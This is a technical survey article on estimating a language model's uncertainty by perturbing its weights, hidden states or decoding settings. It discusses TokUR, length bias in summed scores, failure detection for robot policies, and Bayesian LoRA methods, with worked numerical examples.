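# Estimating a language model's uncertainty by perturbing its weights, decoding settings and hidden states

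## What does disturbing a model tell us about its uncertainty?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in response to a prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers are fluent whether or not its training data covered the subject, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer, or each step of an answer, a number that should be high where the model is likely to be wrong. A system can use that number to decide when to abstain, ask the user what they meant, or look the fact up.

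The usual estimators calculate a model's uncertainty from its output without changing the model. Another family of methods changes the model slightly and measures how much its answers or probabilities shift. These deliberate changes, called perturbations, can be applied to the model's weights, to the intermediate values it computes, or to the settings that control how its probabilities are turned into text. The perturbation strength is the number that sets the size of the change, such as the standard deviation of random noise added to a weight. Most experiments have used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers know little about how well the results apply to the largest commercial systems.

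### How a prompt becomes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide a transformer's computation into three phases. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in:

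h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector h(ℓ) that the model holds for a token after layer ℓ is the token's hidden state. In the last phase an "unembedding" matrix converts the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

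If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most likely token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2.

Temperature is one of the decoding settings, which determine how token probabilities are turned into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after excluding less likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the example above loses its third token. The model then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation for the next one.

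Weights, activations and decoding settings affect different stages of this process. The weights are the entries of all the model's matrices. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations, which include hidden states, are the intermediate values that the weights produce from a particular prompt. Changing a weight alters the activations that depend on it and, through them, the logits. Changing an activation alters only what the network later computes from it. Changing a decoding setting leaves the weights, activations and logits the same for any given prefix and affects only how tokens are chosen, so it can reveal only the spread already present in the model's probabilities.

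That spread can still matter. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on The Addams Family. The model always gave the right name, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy with temperature sampling.

### What the output alone reveals

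Output-side methods estimate uncertainty from an unaltered model's token probabilities, sampled answers or stated confidence. They are the baselines that any perturbation method has to beat. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives standard definitions of them.

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

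Token entropy is calculated from the whole probability distribution at one position, including the tokens the model did not choose. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, which gives entropy in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

Measuring disagreement among samples requires only the model's text output. Researchers run the same prompt several times with random sampling and count how often the answers conflict, usually with a small classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

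Semantic entropy combines the last two ideas. It groups answers with the same meaning, then takes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples contain "10 cents" six times, "$0.10" twice and "5 cents" twice. The entropy is 0.95 nats over the three strings, but 0.50 nats over the two meanings, which have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2.

One can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "True" as its confidence.

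These methods fail in known ways. A token may have low probability only because several synonyms would have worked, and samples may agree on a wrong answer. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a math question all gave the same wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, even though the hidden state lay close to a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty. If the internal state carries information that the output doesn't show, that is a reason to perturb the model's internals.

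### Why a small change might reveal more

An answer that training has fixed firmly should survive small changes to the model. If a fact appeared thousands of times in many forms in the training text, many weights probably contribute to the right token's lead over other tokens, and the effects of small random changes to those weights should mostly cancel out. If the training text contained little about the fact, the lead should be small and easy to reverse. This is an intuition about how networks store facts, and it needs testing.

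When a model chooses between two tokens, a disturbance is more likely to change the answer if their logits are close. If the top token's logit leads by 4, its probability is 0.98, and a disturbance that cuts the lead by 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.97. If the lead is only 0.2, the same disturbance lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.43 and changes the answer. But the original probability of 0.55 already showed that the choice was close, so the disturbance added nothing in this example. Perturbation is worth the extra computation only if equally probable tokens differ in how far their logits move.

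Adding noise to a model can sometimes expose an error that its token probabilities miss. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model keep track of football players who swap positions. At one step the model wrote that Claire was now left midfielder, when she was right midfielder. It gave the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.773, too high to look suspicious. When the researchers added a little random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, the probability of "left" fell to 0.696 and that of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. In the same response, the model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" or "Now" would have served as well. Ranking by probability would therefore have marked "At" as more uncertain than "left", but noise barely changed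 the probability of "At", which fell to 0.248. In log-odds, which directly reflect a logit's lead, "left" shifted by about 0.40 and "At" by about 0.02.

This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the method, and "left" remained the favourite even after the noise. To turn the observation into a score, Wen and colleagues repeat the noise several times and take the variance of the token's log-probability:

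Pert(xₜ) = Var[ ln p(xₜ | earlier embeddings + noise) ]

When the noise is small, the log-probability changes roughly in proportion to it, by an amount that depends on how steeply the log-probability slopes around the original embeddings. The variance is therefore about σ² times the squared length of that slope (the gradient), where σ is the perturbation strength. Doubling a small σ multiplies every token's score by four and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. At larger strengths the approximation fails and the ranking can change, which is one reason the choice of strength matters so much in practice.

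Wen and colleagues also show that, to the same approximation, the variance Pert gives the chance that a noise draw lowers the log-probability by at least c. This chance is Φ(−c/√Pert), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 16 per cent of draws cut the token's probability by about a tenth or more if the standard deviation √Pert is 0.1, but practically none do if it is 0.01.

These methods measure how stable a model's answer is, and a wrong answer can be stable. When Taparia and colleagues asked the same Gemma model for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently answered "The Gangster", but the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". The question is slightly ambiguous, since "first" could mean the first credited role. If training has fixed a mistake as firmly as a fact, the mistake should withstand small changes just as well.

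### Averaging over many models

The usual theoretical justification for perturbing weights is Bayesian. A trained model has one particular set of weights, but other sets would have fitted the training data about as well. The posterior is the probability distribution over the weights that remain plausible given those data. A Bayesian prediction averages over it instead of trusting one set. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, worked this out for models that generate sequences, with machine translation and speech recognition as their test cases. For an input x, an output y, training data D and M copies of the model with weights θ₁ to θ_M, drawn from an approximation to the posterior, the averaged prediction is

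p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

An approximation is unavoidable, since nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network of any size.

The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. It splits exactly into two parts:

total = aleatoric + epistemic

H[ average prediction ] = average of H[ each copy's prediction ] + I(y; θ | x)

Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of each copy's prediction. Researchers interpret this as uncertainty that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the remainder, and it equals the mutual information I between the output and the weights. This is how much one would learn about the answer, on average, from knowing which copy produced it, and it is zero if all copies make the same prediction. Epistemic uncertainty therefore measures disagreement between copies, which researchers interpret as a lack of knowledge.

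Two copies and two possible answers are enough to see the split at work.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The top row before rounding is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368.) The top two rows have the same average and the same total uncertainty. In the top row, each copy makes a fairly confident prediction, but the two predictions conflict. In the middle row, both copies give even odds, which is correct if the question is how a fair coin will land. The bottom row shows why one model is not enough. Its first copy makes the same prediction as the first copy in the top row, so no measure computed from that prediction alone could distinguish the two cases.

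With M equally weighted copies, epistemic uncertainty cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.69 for two copies and 1.61 for five, so values from experiments with different numbers of copies are hard to compare directly.

Uncertainty is harder to compute for a whole answer than for a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, and the exact formula sums over all of them. Malinin and Gales replace the sum with samples. For the estimate that needs the least computation, they generate a text from the averaged model, compute the mutual information at each token, and take the mean over the tokens. This requires no computation beyond running the copies, but the estimate does not converge to the true sequence-level value, however many samples are drawn. They judged that it could still be useful.

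The arithmetic works for any collection of copies, however they were made. Calling the result "epistemic" further assumes that the copies are plausible models given the training data, which may not be true of copies made by adding arbitrary noise to a finished model. Liang and colleagues note that several recent authors doubt whether the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits language models at all.

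The approach is older than language models. In Bayesian neural networks, as Kang and colleagues recount, researchers approximated the posterior with techniques such as variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to it, or the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around the trained weights. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed a substitute that takes less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network while it makes predictions. A year later Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, which train several networks independently and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model several times, so later work has looked for copies that take less computation to produce. One source is the LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning with LoRA trains two small matrices, B and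 A, and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix, so each new copy requires training only the small matrices.

### How researchers judge a score

There are no correct uncertainty scores to compare against, so researchers check whether a model's scores are related to its mistakes, mostly with two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Researchers compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

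Suppose a model gives five answers. The three right ones have confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the two wrong ones have 0.96 and 0.95. Both wrong answers rank below all the right ones, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 and only 60 per cent of the answers are correct, so the calibration error is 0.37 if all five share a bin. Anyone who read these confidences as probabilities of being correct would be misled. Liang and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen. If every answer has a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error is zero but AUROC is 0.5.

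This matters especially for perturbation methods, because their raw scores are variances or entropies, not probabilities that an answer is right. A curve fitted on labelled examples can convert the scores into probabilities. As long as the curve preserves the order of the scores, AUROC does not change, so this conversion can repair calibration but not a poor ranking. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested scores against correctness, and 81 of these reported only ranking measures.

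Both measures depend on how answers are marked correct. Taparia and colleagues accept an answer if its word overlap with the reference reaches a fixed threshold, while other teams use exact matching or have another language model judge the meaning. The same uncertainty score can do well under one rule and worse under another, so AUROC figures from different papers are only loosely comparable.

### What can be varied

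Three taxonomies from 2026 sort uncertainty methods partly by what changes from one run to the next. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a chain in which the input and the weights determine the token probabilities, and decoding turns those into text. It locates uncertainty at each of these four places. Liang and colleagues classify methods by what they resample: the weights, the input, the output or nothing. Taparia and colleagues vary one thing at a time, computing semantic entropy across five paraphrases of the prompt, five LoRA adapters trained from different random seeds, or five answers under a given decoding strategy.

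None of these schemes treats activations as a separate target for perturbation. Ou and colleagues treat the computation from input and weights to token probabilities as one step, although it includes the hidden states. Liang and colleagues have a category for methods that read hidden states. It includes CCPS, which makes directed changes to those states, but they list CCPS as resampling nothing. A table of perturbation methods is more useful if activations have their own row.

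| What varies | What stays the same | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prompt, decoding settings | TokUR (random noise in the weights); BLoB (a learned distribution over LoRA adapters); ensembles of LoRA adapters |
| Activations | Prompt, weights, decoding settings | Embedding noise of Wen and colleagues; CCPS |
| Decoding settings | Prompt, weights, logits for a given prefix | Comparison of greedy, beam, temperature, top-k and top-p decoding by Taparia and colleagues |

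The table omits prompt paraphrasing because it changes the wording of the question and leaves the model unchanged. The row for decoding settings covers only methods that change the temperature or the cut-off and compare the results. Drawing ten answers at one fixed temperature is ordinary sampling, which is an output-side method.

Unlike aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, scores from different rows do not add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues observe that the sources behind their own three scores interact, since an ambiguous prompt spreads probability over several readings and so also makes the sampled answers more varied. A high score under one kind of change suggests where the instability enters, but the same instability may also raise the score under another.

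## Can random noise in a frozen model's weights expose wrong answers?

The simplest way to get several versions of a model is to add random numbers to the finished model's weights, which requires no training. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. In one example, two delivery workers earn $9,600 and $7,200, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters has to give the difference. The model subtracted the larger number from the smaller. Its uncertainty score rose sharply at the reversed numbers and again at the minus sign in the final answer.

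The unaltered model's probabilities may have dipped at the same places, however, so the example does not show that the noise was needed.

### How the noise enters the weights

TokUR adds random noise to the query and key matrices of the attention heads in every layer. These matrices turn hidden states into the vectors that determine how much each position draws on each earlier token, so the noise changes which parts of the text the model uses at each step.

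For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the method starts with a singular value decomposition:

W₀ = U diag(d) Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the matrix's output, and the numbers in d give how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of them. TokUR keeps the r′ columns with the largest stretch, which form a matrix U′. It then fills a matrix ε with n × r′ independent Gaussian random numbers, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds the product of the two:

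W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

Here σ is the perturbation strength. The default settings are r′ = 8 and σ = 0.1.

The query matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which gives these shapes:

| Matrix | Shape | Entries | When TokUR needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | Already in the model |
| U′ | 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 | Computed once |
| ε | 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 | New for each noise draw |

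Independent noise in every weight would take 16.8 million random numbers for this one matrix. TokUR needs 512 times fewer.

The perturbed matrix maps an input vector h to Wh = W₀h + U′(εᵀh). Here εᵀh consists of eight random numbers, each with a standard deviation of σ times the length of h, and U′ spreads them over the eight directions in which the original matrix responds most strongly. With the default settings, the output shifts by about 0.28 times the length of h, although a typical weight changes by only about 0.004.

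Zhang and colleagues treat this distribution of weights as an approximation to the posterior. That is generous, because the training data determine the distribution's centre, W₀, and the eight directions, but not the size of the noise, which is the same for every matrix. TokUR takes its low-rank form from methods for fine-tuned adapters, which do learn or search for a suitable size.

### From noisy copies to one score

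The unperturbed model writes the answer, so the noise cannot make the answer worse. Noisy copies, two by default, then process the same prompt and answer and give a probability distribution for the next token at every position. From these distributions TokUR computes the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of each token and adds each of them up over the answer:

U(answer) = Σₜ U(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

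Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum is an unbiased estimate of the uncertainty in the whole distribution of answers to a prompt, so averaging it over many answers gives that uncertainty. The proof assumes that answers are drawn from the averaged predictions of the noisy copies, but TokUR generates them with the unperturbed weights. The proof also applies to the prompt as a whole, so it does not guarantee that a wrong answer will score higher than a right answer to the same prompt.

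For small noise, a short calculation shows what the epistemic part measures. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, the first of which has probability p. Then

epistemic ≈ ½ p(1 − p) × variance of the first token's logit lead across copies

If the lead is 0.2 above its average in one copy and 0.2 below in the other, the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.005 nats when the average lead is 0 (an even choice), but only 0.00035 nats when it is 4. The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is large for the same tokens that have high entropy. So the epistemic score contains much of what ordinary entropy measures.

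### Fresh noise for every token, or one noisy model per answer

TokUR draws fresh noise at every token. The averaged probability of an answer is then a product of averages, with a new set of weights θₜ at each step:

p(y | x) = Πₜ E[ p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, θₜ) ]

The alternative is to keep each noisy copy of the model fixed for the whole answer, then average the copies' products of token probabilities. This fits the Bayesian argument better, since a plausible model has the same weights from the first token to the last. It also limits the epistemic uncertainty of the entire answer to ln M for M copies, or 0.69 nats for two. With fresh noise at each token, the limit applies to each token separately, so the score can keep growing with the answer's length and can reach 208 nats over 300 tokens.

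Zhang and colleagues regard the fixed version as incompatible with token-by-token generation. They compared it with fresh noise by using the scores to choose among Llama-3.2-1B's candidate solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Fresh noise gave higher accuracy with all three scores. The team did not repeat the comparison for detecting wrong answers, where the growth of the sum matters most.

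### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments cover MATH500, 1,300 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 5,000 harder problems from the DeepScaleR collection. A program checked whether each final answer equalled the reference numerically or symbolically, so the marking is more certain than it would be for open questions.

The output-side baselines include Self-Certainty, which measures how far each token distribution is from uniform over the vocabulary, and DeepConf, which uses the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

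| Score | Over the answer | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR, epistemic | sum | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.849 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | sum | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.853 |
| TokUR, total | sum | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.853 |
| Self-Certainty | average | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.767 |
| DeepConf | average | 0.719 | 0.833 | 0.731 |
| Token entropy | average | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.559 |
| Log-probability | average | 0.554 | 0.722 | 0.528 |
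| Log-probability | sum | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.846 |

On MATH500, TokUR's epistemic score outperforms Self-Certainty by a wide margin and token entropy by an even wider one. On GSM8K, DeepConf outperforms all three TokUR scores, and the epistemic score is the weakest of the three.

The summed log-probability, in the bottom row, performs about as well as the epistemic score without using any noise. It is the logarithm of the sequence probability, one of the oldest scores. It comes within 0.015 of the epistemic score on MATH500, beats it on GSM8K, and nearly equals it on DeepScaleR. If a user kept only the more trustworthy half of the MATH500 answers, 72.4 per cent of them would be correct using the epistemic score, 72.3 per cent using the summed log-probability, and 74.0 per cent using the aleatoric score.

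Most of the apparent advantage over token entropy therefore comes from comparing a sum with an average.

### How much of the score is length

A sum grows with the number of tokens. An answer of 100 tokens at 0.2 nats each scores 20, while one of 300 tokens at 0.1 nats each scores 30, even though the model was more certain at every step of the longer answer. This bias happens to help on mathematics problems, because harder problems need longer solutions and a model that has gone wrong may continue for a long time without reaching a result.

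Zhang and colleagues checked this in an appendix by computing the scores both ways and by adding a baseline that uses nothing but the length of the answer. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Score | MATH500, average | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, sum | DeepScaleR, average | DeepScaleR, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, no noise | 0.571 | – | 0.712 | – | 0.561 | – |
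| Log-probability, no noise | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 | 0.538 | 0.826 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.570 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.835 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.616 | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.829 |
| Length alone | – | 0.763 | – | 0.657 | – | 0.787 |

Counting tokens gives an AUROC of 0.763 on MATH500, not far below the best score in the table. Length is a legitimate clue to an error, but measuring it takes no extra computation. Summing also does not help every score. Self-Certainty measures confidence, so summing it gives long answers higher confidence, and its AUROC on MATH500 falls from 0.712 to 0.238.

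The averaged columns test the noise better, and there the aleatoric score matches ordinary token entropy to within 0.003 on all three sets. This is expected if the noise is small, because the average entropy of slightly altered copies is close to the entropy of the original. Zhang and colleagues do not report summed token entropy, but it would probably do about as well as the summed aleatoric score.

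The averaged epistemic score, by contrast, beats token entropy by 0.046 on MATH500 and by 0.060 on DeepScaleR, but loses to it by 0.052 on GSM8K. Noise therefore seems to add some information on the harder problems, although an AUROC of about 0.62 is weak. Averaging also does not fully control for length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that probability-based scores can keep a length bias even after such normalisation. A stricter test, which Zhang and colleagues did not run, would compare right and wrong answers of about the same length.

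The two summed scores are close for Qwen-2.5-3B as well as for Llama. With Qwen, the aleatoric score beat the epistemic one by 0.826 to 0.790 on MATH500 and by 0.788 to 0.708 on GSM8K. The epistemic score measures disagreement between copies, which is the reason for adding noise, but it is often not the most useful part of the output.

### Noise strength and the number of copies

Zhang and colleagues also varied σ for Llama-3.2-1B. All three uncertainties rose steadily as the noise grew, then rose sharply once σ passed about 0.2. They take the jump as a sign that the noisy weights are too far from the trained ones to be useful. Very weak noise gave the epistemic score no meaningful advantage over log-likelihood, and very strong noise lowered the AUROC of all three scores. They chose σ = 0.1 on this basis, so the choice depended on answers already marked right or wrong.

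The results table has no row for TokUR without noise (σ = 0). The epistemic score could not have one, because it measures how much predictions differ between copies of the model, and without noise the copies are identical. The closest substitute is the summed log-probability.

Two noisy copies may be too few for a stable epistemic score. Over three runs with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the AUROC of the epistemic score had a standard deviation of 0.016, against 0.0002 for the aleatoric score. The epistemic score measures disagreement between the copies, which depends heavily on the noise drawn, while the aleatoric score is their average entropy, which is stable. In an earlier version of the paper, which used five copies, the averaged epistemic score of Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.742 on GSM8K, slightly above token entropy at 0.729. That score fell to 0.660 in the current version, which uses two. Other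 parts of the experiment also changed, so the number of copies may not fully explain the drop.

Another result suggests that the epistemic score measures something distinct from aleatoric uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature at which Llama-3.2-1B wrote its MATH500 answers, aleatoric uncertainty rose markedly while epistemic uncertainty barely changed.

### Puzzles, code and facts

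The tests outside mathematics used Qwen-2.5-3B. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.478 for the best baseline, Self-Certainty. The corresponding figures were 0.697 and 0.505 for counting the legs of the animals in a list, and 0.601 and 0.506 for tracking the colours of a rotating cube. Even the best baseline was therefore close to chance on all three tasks. These gaps are much larger than any on the mathematics problems, but the check on length covers only mathematics, so it is unclear how much of them is due to the noise. The aleatoric score again did about as well as the epistemic score on the first two tasks. On the cube task it was 0.035 lower, but the spread between runs was nearly as large.

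TokUR had no clear advantage on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, DeepConf reached 0.636, TokUR's total score reached 0.632, and its epistemic score reached 0.606, about the same as plain token entropy.

FactScore comes closest to testing for missing knowledge, because it measures the share of individual statements in a long text that are true. Qwen's texts had a precision of 52.4 per cent overall, 61.5 per cent in the half with the lowest aleatoric scores, and 45.3 per cent in the half with the lowest epistemic scores. Selecting for low epistemic scores, which measure disagreement between copies, therefore gave less accurate texts than no selection. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, but it casts doubt on whether the epistemic score reflects lack of knowledge, as it is supposed to.

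### Choosing among candidate solutions

When a model writes many solutions to one problem, an uncertainty score can help decide which to trust. Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate solution and combined the candidates by voting. They averaged the scores over tokens for this task, so the results don't depend on the advantage that a summed score has on long answers.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 48.6 per cent of MATH500 with one attempt. With 64 candidates, voting with the epistemic score reached 60.9 per cent, compared with 59.4 for log-likelihood, 59.7 for DeepConf and 59.4 for the aleatoric score. With 512 candidates, it reached 67.0 per cent, while the three noise-free scores reached between 65.0 and 65.4. The epistemic score had a similar lead over log-likelihood on the smaller Llama model with 64 candidates, at 35.4 per cent compared with 33.3.

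These gains are modest, at one to two percentage points, and most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from having many candidates. Still, they are better evidence that noise helps than the detection results are, because the epistemic score beats both the noise-free scores and the aleatoric score under a fairer comparison. The advantage does not fully hold on GSM8K, where the larger model reached about 91 per cent with 256 candidates whichever of these scores it used, and the aleatoric score was slightly ahead of the epistemic one with the smaller model.

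Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose among incomplete solutions. In particle filtering, Llama-3.2-1B developed 16 partial solutions at once, and after each step the program duplicated those with good scores and dropped others. Accuracy on MATH500 was 28.9 per cent with the epistemic score, 26.3 with log-likelihood and 25.2 with the aleatoric score. They describe the gain as slight.

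### The same noise in robot policies

TokUR is one of several methods that alter a trained model's weights without retraining it. Ou and colleagues list two others in their survey, MP and EMP, and class them as Bayesian methods that need full access to the weights and a medium amount of computation. Robotics, where token probabilities are often unavailable, offers a more revealing comparison.

Vision-language-action models take camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and produce movements. Many of them output continuous numbers instead of tokens, so there is no token entropy to compute. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added low-rank noise to such models in order to predict when a robot would fail. Their noise has the form

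ΔW = (σ / √n) ABᵀ

where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, and A and B are both random, with 64 columns each. The noise therefore falls in random directions instead of the matrix's strongest ones. It goes into the feed-forward blocks, in every layer but the first. Because of the different scaling, a value of σ here is not comparable with the same value in TokUR.

Unlike TokUR, Lee and Har keep each noise draw fixed for a whole episode, so that each copy represents one consistent model over time. They do not test drawing fresh noise at each step. The unperturbed model controls the robot, while four noisy copies predict the movements they would have made in the same situation. The uncertainty score is the variance of the predicted movements across all five models, averaged over the last five predictions.

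The main test used the robot policy π0.5 in 6,000 simulated runs on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the standard tasks by changing the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. In one failure, the robot picked up the bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been in training, and the score passed its alarm threshold before the mistake. Weight noise predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.866. The most direct competitor varies only the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements, much like drawing several answers from an unaltered language model. It reached 0.814, and weight noise beat it in all 12 groups of runs.

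Another sampling method, which measures the spread of the predicted hand positions, averaged 0.843 and did better than weight noise in six of the 12 groups. The result is therefore stronger evidence of an advantage over one way of scoring samples than over sampling in general. Run length may also affect the scores, as answer length can, because each run's score is the highest value it reaches and failed runs often continue until the time limit. This may raise all the AUROC figures, though every method had the same benefit.

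One noisy copy alongside the original was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.852. The strength of the noise mattered far more than the number of copies. In simulation, the best noise strength, σ, was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT. After Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box with a real robot arm, the best value was 0.1. At 0.3, half the best value in simulation, AUROC fell to 0.400, which is worse than guessing. They needed 30 recorded runs, ten of them failures, to find a good value.

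With the noise strength set this way, Lee and Har replaced the green cup with a black one and recorded 30 successes and 20 failures. Weight noise reached an AUROC of 0.862, ahead of both sampling methods. A small network trained to recognise hidden states from successful runs did better, at 0.948. They suggest that such a novelty detector is hard to beat in a single, tightly constrained task because anything unfamiliar is likely to lead to failure.

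## How is a distribution over weights obtained for a fine-tuned model?

Researchers who fine-tune a model have the fine-tuning data and change only a small part of the model, so they can estimate a posterior for the changed weights. TokUR instead adds noise, at a level its designers chose, to weights whose training data are mostly unavailable.

### Why only the adapter is uncertain

A Gaussian distribution over weights needs a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair. A model with 7 billion weights has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which is too many covariances to store or estimate. LoRA makes the problem much smaller because it changes only B and A. If the frozen matrix W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is usually 8 in this research. With r = 8 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

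Most Bayesian methods for language models therefore treat W₀ as known exactly and put a distribution only on the adapter. They sample several adapters from this distribution, often ten, and average the predictions.

The posterior then depends on the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data, so the copies differ on what the fine-tuning data did not determine. Their differences may not reveal a false fact learned in pretraining, because that fact is stored in W₀, which is identical in every copy.

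Nearly all the tests use multiple-choice questions. Researchers read the logits of the answer letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Each answer is therefore a single token, and its length doesn't affect its probability. Besides accuracy and calibration error, they report log-loss, the average of −ln p for the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it has a probability of 0.1, so log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that spread its probability evenly would score 1.39 on four options and 0.69 on two.

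### Ensembles, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB

The most direct approach is to fine-tune several adapters separately. They end up with different weights because each starts from a different random initialization and sees the examples in a different order. But training makes each adapter a best fit to the data instead of drawing it at random from all the plausible ones, so the collection only loosely approximates a posterior over weights.

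Teams also combine the adapters differently. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, 2024) trained three adapters and averaged their logits, while Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026) trained ten and averaged their probabilities. Suppose there are two options, and one adapter favours the right one by 4 logits while another gives even odds. Averaging the logits gives the right option a probability of 0.88, and averaging the probabilities gives it 0.74. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the probabilities, and averaging the logits instead tends to produce more confident predictions.

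Laplace-LoRA, by Yang and colleagues, needs only one trained adapter. It estimates the spread from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data have pinned that weight down. If the loss barely rises, many other values would have done. The method uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F measures the curvature and λ is the strength of a prior that favours weights near zero. For a single weight with λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5.

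To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA assumes that the logits change linearly with the adapter's weights. If J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each weight, and Σ is the covariance of the weights, the logits have covariance JΣJᵀ. For example, if a logit depends on a single weight with standard deviation 0.5 and rises by 2 for each unit increase in that weight, the logit has a standard deviation of 1. The method can sample logits from this distribution without rerunning the model for each sample, but it has to compute the slopes for every question.

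The covariance matrix is still too large to handle easily, since it would have 4.3 billion entries for the adapter of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Yang and colleagues approximate it with products of smaller matrices and then compress those, according to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025).

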